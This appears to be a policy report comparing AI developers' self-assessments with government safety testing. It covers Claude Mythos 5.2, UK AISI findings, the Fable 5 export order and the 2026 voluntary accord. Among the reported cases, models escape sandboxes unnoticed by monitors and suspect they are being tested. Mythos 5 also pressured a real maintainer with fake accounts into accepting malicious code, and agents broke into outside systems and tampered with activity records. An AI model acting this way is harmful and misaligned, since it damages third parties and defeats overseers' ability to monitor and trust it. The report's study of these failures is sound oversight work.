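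Joint testing with American developers led to the repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic described in September 2025. OpenAI fixed weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. These could have let an outsider take control of what the agent was doing. At Anthropic, the testers found ways to disguise forbidden requests so that the filters on its Claude models missed them. Anthropic closed individual gaps, but one weakness was too general for a simple patch, so the company redesigned part of the system.

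## How government tests compare with a company's own assessment

A developer can test its own model for longer than any government tester, which usually has access for a few weeks on terms the developer accepted. But the developer also decides what counts as a pass and loses money if the model fails, whereas a government tester does not depend on the model's sales. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is the best recent case for comparing the two kinds of testing, because Anthropic and UK AISI both tested it before release and some results from each are public.

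### How a company assesses its own model

The thresholds in a self-assessment come from the company's safety framework, a policy that ties dangerous abilities to extra protections. Anthropic can rewrite its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on two updated thresholds, one for models that automate AI research and one for models that could help develop new biological or chemical weapons. Changing a threshold can be sensible, because companies learn more about the dangers as models improve. But a reader comparing two successive models that both fell below a threshold would need to check that it was the same threshold.

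The company's staff then run most of the tests, and outsiders run some by invitation. For Mythos 5.2, the outsiders included UK AISI and METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own. In one exercise, participants used the model for a project on either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 people in the bacteriophage group and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earths group said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

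Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 did not reach the second of its biology thresholds. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the model's system card, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that decision but complained that nobody could tell what higher number would have changed it. Mowshowitz wrote that such judgements are ultimately "a function of vibes", though most turn out well.

Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and Mowshowitz disagreed outright. METR had just estimated that AI was making this research about 1.9 times faster inside the company, and possibly up to three times faster. An outside tester can check such a figure, but can't use it to prove the company's conclusion wrong if the threshold is vague.

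Anthropic also reviews a new model before employees start using it, and has Claude review the risk assessment, though Claude is not an independent reviewer. The company then decides what to release. In April 2026, it chose not to make Mythos Preview generally available because the model's capabilities had grown so much. For the next version, it offered the same model in two forms: Fable 5, with extra safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a few trusted partners.

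### Where each side has the advantage

| | Company self-assessment | Government test |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The weights, training records and logs of internal use | Whatever the agreement allows, often including a version without safeguards |
| Expertise | Deep knowledge of its own model | Less knowledge of each model, but experience with several companies' models |
| Threat knowledge | Public research and misuse seen on its own service | Intelligence on real attackers, if cleared staff are available |
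| Incentives | A delay costs sales, but a disaster would cost more | No sales at stake, but political pressure and a need to keep developers willing |
| Time | From training until long after release | Usually a few weeks before release, sometimes more afterwards |
| Coverage | Any risk the company chooses, mainly in its own models | Fewer risks across more companies, with gaps when a developer withholds a model |
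| Publication | Detailed, but the company selects the contents | Detailed for open-weight models, sparse for unreleased American ones |

The developer's most useful advantage may be that it has more time to observe the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before employees could use the model widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after the review, while the company was monitoring employees' use. A government team with a few weeks and a set of prepared tasks could easily have missed it too. The institute still considers pre-deployment evaluation necessary, but wants developers to rely more on gradual releases and monitoring of models in use. Government testers could get some of the same benefit from records of internal use, if they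 asked for them, although those records may contain trade secrets.

The government's main advantage is being able to compare different companies' models. The UK's AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. A company can test its competitors' public models, but it rarely gets access to competitors' models before release or without safeguards. If models from four developers all fail in the same way, a government tester is well placed to notice that the problem is industry-wide.

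That advantage shrinks when a developer withholds a model. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described this as the first time UK AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The institute tested Mythos 5.2 but had no pre-release results for the previous version.

Companies often publish more about a particular model than governments do. Anthropic's August report has more than 60 pages on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), UK AISI's first trends report gave aggregated results. These help readers follow the technology but not judge one company's product.

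Even a long document is hard for an outsider to verify. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that system card with earlier ones and with OpenAI's and Google's to see how transparent and verifiable they were. Its reviewers did not test the models. Reviewers who work only from documents can spot a missing explanation but can't know about a bad result that the company left out.

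### Claude Mythos 5.2, tested by both sides

Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are again one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". It had raised the rating from "very low" with Mythos 5.1, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain how its models behave.

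The rating is a judgement about a long argument that Anthropic set out in its August report and updated for the new model. The company argues that its models probably don't have strong hidden abilities and are unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways it hasn't noticed. It also argues that if a model did misbehave, Anthropic's controls would probably prevent a catastrophe. Those controls include monitoring and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach. Anthropic lists several weaknesses in the argument, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

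UK AISI did not give the model a risk rating. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is about monitorability, meaning how easily a monitor can catch an AI system doing something it shouldn't. The monitor is often a second AI model that reads the first one's actions, written reasoning or both. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how oversight was likely to change. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected.

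The published figures for Mythos 5.2 measure four different things:

| What the testers measured | Tester | Mythos 5.2 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox | Anthropic | 3.1% of scenarios | Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5: 39% |
| Suspicion of a test shaped a choice, judging by the model's internal activity | Anthropic | 43% of audit transcripts | Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.1: 35% |
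| Considered whether it was in an evaluation | UK AISI | 96% of runs in one test | Not given |
| Escaped a weakly protected sandbox without setting off an alarm | UK AISI | 45% of attempts, leaving out refusals | Earlier models: below 15% |

The first row comes from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and the second from cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's work, gives the UK figures in more detail.

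The 3.1% and 45% figures are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic recorded how often the model strayed outside its limits, while UK AISI had the model try to escape and counted how often it succeeded. So Anthropic's result is about the model's inclinations, and UK AISI's is mostly about its abilities.

The institute's 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to take part. If the model made an attempt in all the others, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The version under test had its safeguards turned off, the sandbox was the weakest that the institute used, and the monitor saw the model's actions but not its reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Still, the comparison with earlier models is worrying because it suggests that this kind of monitor is becoming less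 useful as models improve.

The 43% and 96% figures differ mostly because they use different definitions. For Anthropic's figure, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it chose to do. For the British figure, the model only had to consider that it might be in a test. The two teams also used different scenarios, so the same model could easily produce both figures.

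UK AISI's findings weaken two parts of Anthropic's argument for its "low" rating. If the model usually suspects it is being tested, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence that it has no hidden misalignment. If it can sometimes escape without alerting a monitor, monitoring is less likely to stop it. The findings don't directly contradict the rating, because a model that suspects nearly every test may still be safe. The rating may still be right, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with it, but the case for it now depends more on protections that work whatever the model intends, such as a sandbox with no way out.

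Much less is public about what the Commerce centre found. Mowshowitz's review goes through the Mythos 5.2 card section by section and has headings for the tests by UK AISI and METR, but none for the centre. The centre may well have tested the model under its agreement with Anthropic, but without its findings, a reader can't tell whether it agreed with Anthropic about the model or looked at misalignment at all. The clearest public evidence that the centre's findings have changed a product is still the repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic described in September 2025.

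### What evaluation awareness does to a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. It is a problem only if the model behaves differently because of it. Under Anthropic's written principles, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks it takes to be real and in 1% of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects 96% of test runs, the testers will see misbehaviour in about 1.4% of them (0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10%). If it suspects only 5% of its users' tasks, users will see misbehaviour in about 9.6% of them. The test would then understate the problem by a factor of seven, and repeating it would not correct the error.

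Testers can compare runs in which the model suspected a test with runs in which it didn't, but if it suspected a test in 96% of 500 runs, only about 20 runs are left for comparison. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 20, the testers could rule out only rates of misbehaviour above about 14%. The comparison also depends on the model mentioning its suspicion in its written reasoning. UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, compared with about six minutes for previously tested models. A model that can reason this much without writing anything down could also suspect a test without mentioning it.

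Suspicion can make behaviour worse as well as better. In July 2026, UK AISI (2026) identified an incident in its own hacking tests, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also examined it. The institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and real internet access deliberately left on. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute found no real-world harm.

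Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has reasoned that everything is simulated.

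That advice is sound, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones during a test could make the same mistake in real use. For the same reason, testers should treat bad behaviour as a fault even when the model suspects it is being tested. Good behaviour under that suspicion is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

Anthropic and UK AISI investigated the incident separately, which allows a second comparison between a company's judgement and a government's. Both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the test. Anthropic has an interest in the first explanation, but the second is hard to disprove, since any improvement in a test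 could come from the model recognising it.

cheema's main complaint about the Mythos 5.2 card is that it gives almost no estimate of this effect. Anthropic measured how often awareness shaped a choice, but readers can't tell from that whether the model's choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Anthropic could find out more easily than a government tester could. With access to the model's internal activity, its researchers can try to suppress the signs of suspicion and see whether the behaviour changes. They can also build tests from records of real use, which look less artificial than an invented office or network.

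Other developers have the same problem. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and it supplements fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI also found its agents wrote much less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored. In UK AISI's tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

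All this limits how much a government test can add as a second opinion. Agreement between two tests is reassuring when they are unlikely to share the same mistake. If a model recognises both the company's test and the government's, both teams can get a falsely reassuring result for the same reason.

### The record of self-assessment

The best evidence that companies act on their own tests is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. No government is known to have ordered the delay, and a month without a new flagship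 model costs a company like OpenAI a great deal.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed the product line by weeks. A working safety process should look roughly like this, with the company finding a fault, spending time on it and shipping a better model. But outsiders learn that a company has held back a model only if the company announces it or someone leaks the news. They can't count the cases in which a company found a similar fault and released the model anyway.

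Companies have also published unfavourable findings about their own models. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions. OpenAI reported a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, and disclosed that its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity. METR found no evidence that the agents had succeeded in falsifying their reasoning.

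The 2026 incidents in which agents left their test environments are the strongest evidence against relying on companies alone. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 test transcripts had found three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case, from January. The company found them in August while assembling material for METR.

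All four cases happened in tests that the same outside partner had built. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found no further cases as serious.

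Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure and for the size of the second search. But it took about seven months to find the January case, and found it while preparing to show its records to an outsider. After the incident, it was still rating the risk from misalignment as "very low". It later raised the rating to "low", which shows that the company revises its judgement, but it can do so only after it finds a problem.

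Government testers have had accidents too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately left internet access on for the tests in which Mythos 5 attacked real people. In an earlier case, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking task. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default in its cyber tests. Government tests of dangerous models can be dangerous, and a tester with a small staff has fewer people to monitor them.

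### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company's own tests depend on its employees being willing to report bad results. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company's investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

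The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company is entitled to control who sends unreleased information to outsiders, even outsiders it works with. But METR depends on OpenAI's staff to explain their findings and point out where to look, and staff who are unsure which conversations could get them fired will probably say less. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were justified without knowing what information the researchers shared and what permission they had, but the dismissals could make their colleagues say less either way.

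Government employees can face this kind of pressure too, as Collin Burns's removal from the Commerce centre suggests. But an OpenAI researcher and a government tester answer to different bosses, so a problem that one keeps quiet about may still reach the public through the other. This is a good reason to have both kinds of test, as long as the government can publish its findings.

### The September accord and its auditors

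The voluntary safety pact that President Trump signed with six companies on 29 September 2026 relies mostly on self-assessment. The six are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord contained four commitments, and a quotation in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes it as nonbinding. It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

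- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The controls are a response to the kind of incident that happened over the summer. The White House says they are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

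The companies had four weeks to hire an auditor, but Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract in December for work that starts in the spring. None of the dated commitments requires anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

The accord also covers a different group of companies from the Commerce centre's agreements. Microsoft has an agreement with the centre but isn't one of the accord's six signatories. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, but the centre hasn't announced a testing agreement with either.

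The clearest difference between a government tester and an auditor the developer pays is that the developer can replace the auditor. If it dislikes an auditor's conclusions, it can hire another the following year, and every auditor knows this. It can also limit the auditor's contract to checking whether the developer followed its own procedures. A developer can refuse to give the Commerce centre a model, but it can't replace the centre with a more lenient one.

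Companies also pay their financial auditors, and investors still find the audits useful. But US law requires public companies to be audited, accounting standards define what the auditors must check, and a regulator inspects the audit firms. AI auditors have no comparable rules yet, so an "external audit" could be anything from a few interviews to months of testing. Proposals to license independent assessors are meant to provide such rules.

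A paid auditor could still do some things better than the government. Under the right contract, it could work inside the company all year, read the logs of internal use and compare the company's promises with what its staff did. It would lack the NSA's intelligence on attackers, so it would be a poor substitute for a classified test of hacking abilities. But an auditor with full access to Anthropic's test records might have found the January incident months earlier. The Commerce centre would have had little chance of finding it, because it sees a model mainly in its own tests.

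## Reporting results and deciding what follows

When the Commerce centre finds a fault in a model, others decide most of what happens next. Suppose its testers find a prompt that gets an unreleased model to write working malware. The developer could retrain the model, a federal buyer could wait for the fix, and the Commerce Secretary could try to restrict who uses it. The public might hear nothing about the fault or the response.

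### Who decides what to do with a result

| Use of the result | Who decides | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Private feedback | The centre chooses what to tell the developer, and the developer chooses what to fix | A repair, often before release |
| Briefing inside government | The centre's leaders, under growing White House supervision | More tests by other agencies, or warnings to hospitals and utilities |
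| Public report | NIST publishes, but White House officials have intervened | Outside checks and better-informed buyers |
| Purchase | The General Services Administration (GSA) and the agency that wants the model | A refusal to buy, or conditions on use |
| Restriction | The Commerce Secretary, through the export-control office, BIS | Some or all users lose access |

Private feedback to developers has the best public record, because it led to the repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2025. The centre has less control over feedback on hacking abilities, because the NSA now leads the classified work. Budd interprets Executive Order 14409 as letting the NSA's director decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. A developer could therefore get a detailed report from the centre on its model's biological abilities but learn very little about its hacking abilities.

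The agreement with the GSA covers USAi, the platform the GSA uses to offer AI models to federal agencies. NIST describes the centre's role as supporting evaluation, which leaves the choice to the buyers. Buyers can also reject a company for reasons unrelated to testing. The Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after a dispute over how the military could use its models.

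The most forceful use of a test result is to justify a restriction, but the centre can't impose one. In the first known case of a restriction, the government acted on evidence from outside the centre.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. In the weeks before, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

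Researchers at Amazon found a narrower technique for prompting Fable 5 that led it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban applied both inside the United States and abroad, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it cut off everyone, including Americans. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the ban as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

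Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that their joint work had "yielded significant progress" and that the company could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government could choose its users. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day.

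Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The government has not said publicly whether the new classifier was the change it wanted. When Mythos 5 came back, Wingrove and Metz found it unclear what Anthropic had needed to do.

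The case for the order looks weak on the public evidence. Anthropic ran the tasks in the Amazon report on other models, and several less capable ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that no American order could withdraw. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the one piece of attack code, even its own small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the technique gave an attacker almost nothing new.

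Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, and its comparison covers only the tasks in one report. Officials may have worried about what the next technique would unlock, because Fable 5 has all the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal told PBS that they were concerned about prompts that could get around protections against cyberattacks and biological weapons. That concern is reasonable, but it applies to every capable model with safeguards. Anthropic made the same point when it objected that such a standard would stop nearly all new releases.

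### Whether the order was lawful

The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* lists two legal authorities the department cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is a regulation on exports for military intelligence in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

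The regulation is a poor match for the order. It concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the order also shut out a programmer in Toronto. The letter also didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve.

A more basic problem is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

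The department could answer that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of using this method, called distillation. But the essay compares distillation to working out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, which is also possible but laborious. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the country still exclude that version.

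The law professor Alan Rozenshtein offers another theory, that some individual answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to make a controlled item. This would avoid the dispute over what counts as a release, because the user does receive the answer. But in its letter, the department restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

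Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied at once. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide the question in this case. An order with a doubtful legal basis can therefore keep a product off the market long enough to hurt the company, and end before a judge considers it.

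### What part the centre's tests played

Nothing public suggests that a test by the Commerce centre led to the order. Anthropic says the Amazon report triggered it. The government had taken part in testing before the launch, but Anthropic did not say in its statement which agency did the work or what it concluded.

The centre did play a part in later events. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This may have helped persuade Lutnick to lift the controls, though no published document shows that it did. Webindia123's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports only that Lutnick announced the government had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5.

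If Anthropic described the centre's view fairly, the centre also thought well of the safeguards in place when the department acted. Either the centre reached that view after 12 June, or the department knew of it and acted anyway. Either way, the government's own testers seem to have had little influence on the decision to shut the models down. But the only source for the centre's view is Anthropic, which benefits from it and would choose the most favourable sentence in a long report. Cybersecurity Dive also took the quotation from Anthropic, so its story does not confirm it.

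A test could have helped more if officials had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a restriction. Anthropic has since started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How much further does it take an attacker than existing tools, including weaker models?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
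- How much skill and effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- How easily can someone find the technique?

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first question. A developer's own answers would not be enough, because it has a commercial reason to rate jailbreaks of its own models as minor. The centre could check the answers to the first two questions by running the same tasks on several companies' models, which its staff already do.

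### Whether developers now wait for approval

Government review remains voluntary, but developers now know that ignoring an objection could lead to a legal order. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. Those requests probably came before the order, in which case the government asked first and used its legal powers when the company refused.

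Two weeks later OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the government had to approve even the partners who got the preview, as Wingrove and Metz reported. Five Democratic senators cited both cases in a letter to the administration on 3 August and asked, among other things, what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a developer to change a model and mention export controls as the alternative (U.S. Senate, 2026).

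The evidence that developers seek permission for every release is much weaker. In its commitments of 30 June, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. It also offered staff and computing power for the tests, but it did not promise to wait for approval. At most, the public record supports the claim that a leading developer will hold back a model with strong hacking abilities if the government objects. For other models, a developer may only need to know that nobody has objected.

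Even that gives officials broad power without written limits. The Brennan Center (2026), a policy institute, called the Fable ban "chaotic" and thought it might preview how the administration will regulate AI. The senators asked for the standards behind restrictions, the names of the officials responsible, and a way for companies to submit evidence and appeal. They also asked how the government would tell an isolated jailbreak from an ability that creates unacceptable risk.

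The senators worried mainly that customers who think an American model could suddenly become unavailable may choose a Chinese one. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June order, but this is weak evidence because share prices can rise for many reasons. Their other example is stronger evidence. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's network in July, that company used a Chinese model to investigate because American models kept refusing to help. Pressure on developers to block every jailbreak will probably make such refusals more common.

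### What stopped in June and what continued

On 9 June, the day Anthropic launched Fable 5, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. The pause was to last while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials were concerned that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

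The Journal relied on unnamed sources. The White House did not deny the report in the reply Gizmodo quotes, which was a general statement about how many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

In November, the Associated Press story carried by ABC News went further and reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". NIST's own list of the centre's work contradicts this:

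| Kind of publication | What happened after 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capability reports on Chinese models | Three appeared: GLM-5.2 on 17 July, Kimi K3 on 23 July and GLM-5.3 on 17 September |
| Results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models | Reportedly dropped |
| Reports on individual American models | None listed for 2026, before or after the instruction |
| Guidance for other testers and developers | Continued, with documents on AI incidents and on uplift |

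The pause may have ended in July, or it may never have covered Chinese models. The Associated Press may have meant American models, since it also wrote that the centre had stopped reporting how safely "certain AI systems" were performing. But the centre was publishing very little about American models before June. NIST lists a joint pre-deployment test with the UK institute from when the centre was called US AISI, and nothing similar from 2026. The instruction may have blocked reports that were nearly ready, but outsiders can't know whether it did.

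Budd, a Republican senator, asked in June for the centre to publish its research "to the extent possible", although the Associated Press dates Congress's questions to August. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick to ask why the centre had been unable to publish its assessments and why it had reportedly removed documents about its agreements with developers. Khanna also asked whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship.

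In its AI Action Plan, the administration told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". That wording lets the centre withhold them, but it is hard to see a security reason to do so, because an attacker gains nothing from learning that a chatbot avoids questions about Tiananmen Square.

### The case for secrecy and the case for publication

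Some results are dangerous to publish. A report that reproduces a working jailbreak gives it to every reader, and the developer may need weeks to fix the weakness. Even a description without the exact words can save an attacker time. Results from classified tests might reveal which targets the government worries about, or what it knows about a hostile group's methods. Rival developers could learn which tools and instructions make a model perform best. Budd argued for publication but accepted that adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with it.

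A promise of secrecy can also make developers more cooperative. A company will probably be more willing to hand over a model without safeguards if it doesn't expect the press to report every failure soon afterwards.

These are good reasons to withhold particular details, but not to withhold every finding. The centre's July report on GLM-5.2 included hacking scores for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview as comparisons, so the government evidently did not think such numbers were too dangerous to release. The centre also reported that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but helped to build attacks when nobody mentioned a criminal purpose. That finding is useful to attackers, but defenders needed it too, and anyone who downloaded the model could have found the weakness within hours.

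Publication lets outsiders find mistakes. For example, readers can ask why two of the centre's reports list different scores for GLM-5.2 on the same hacking benchmark. They can't do this for results that stay inside the government. If the centre's testers use the wrong settings and underestimate how dangerous an American model is in an unpublished test, only the developer's staff are likely to notice, and they have little reason to complain.

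This uneven disclosure also hurts buyers. A hospital choosing between an American and a Chinese model can read about the Chinese model's weaknesses in detail, while the centre's findings on the American one are mostly private. The hospital might wrongly conclude that only the Chinese model has weaknesses.

The Fable case is perhaps the best argument for publishing the centre's findings. If the centre had released even a short summary of its view of the safeguards, Congress and the public could have compared the order with the government's own tests. Instead they had to rely on Anthropic's account and on officials who would not give details.

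Software security offers a workable compromise. Researchers who find a flaw commonly tell the manufacturer first and publish after a set period, even if the repair isn't finished. The centre could do the same with jailbreaks, but never publish the exact prompts. The fixed date is important. The June pause was supposed to last only while the government implemented the executive order, but nobody announced what would end it. A White House official said in August that the framework was complete, but by December NIST had still listed no report on an American model.

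### White House supervision of the centre

In October 2026, the plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House became public. They would answer to Cairncross and Kratsios. According to Reuters, the administration's stated reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which a White House official said had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. The officials' names are not public.

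Two former government officials told the Associated Press that, by November, the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration would politicise decisions on serious subjects such as biological weapons, and alter or mute findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving the work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

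The administration has a point about coordination. In June, one part of the Commerce Department shut down a model whose safeguards another part apparently rated highly. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the executive order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. If the people who run the tests attend meetings about restrictions, they can at least explain what a result means.

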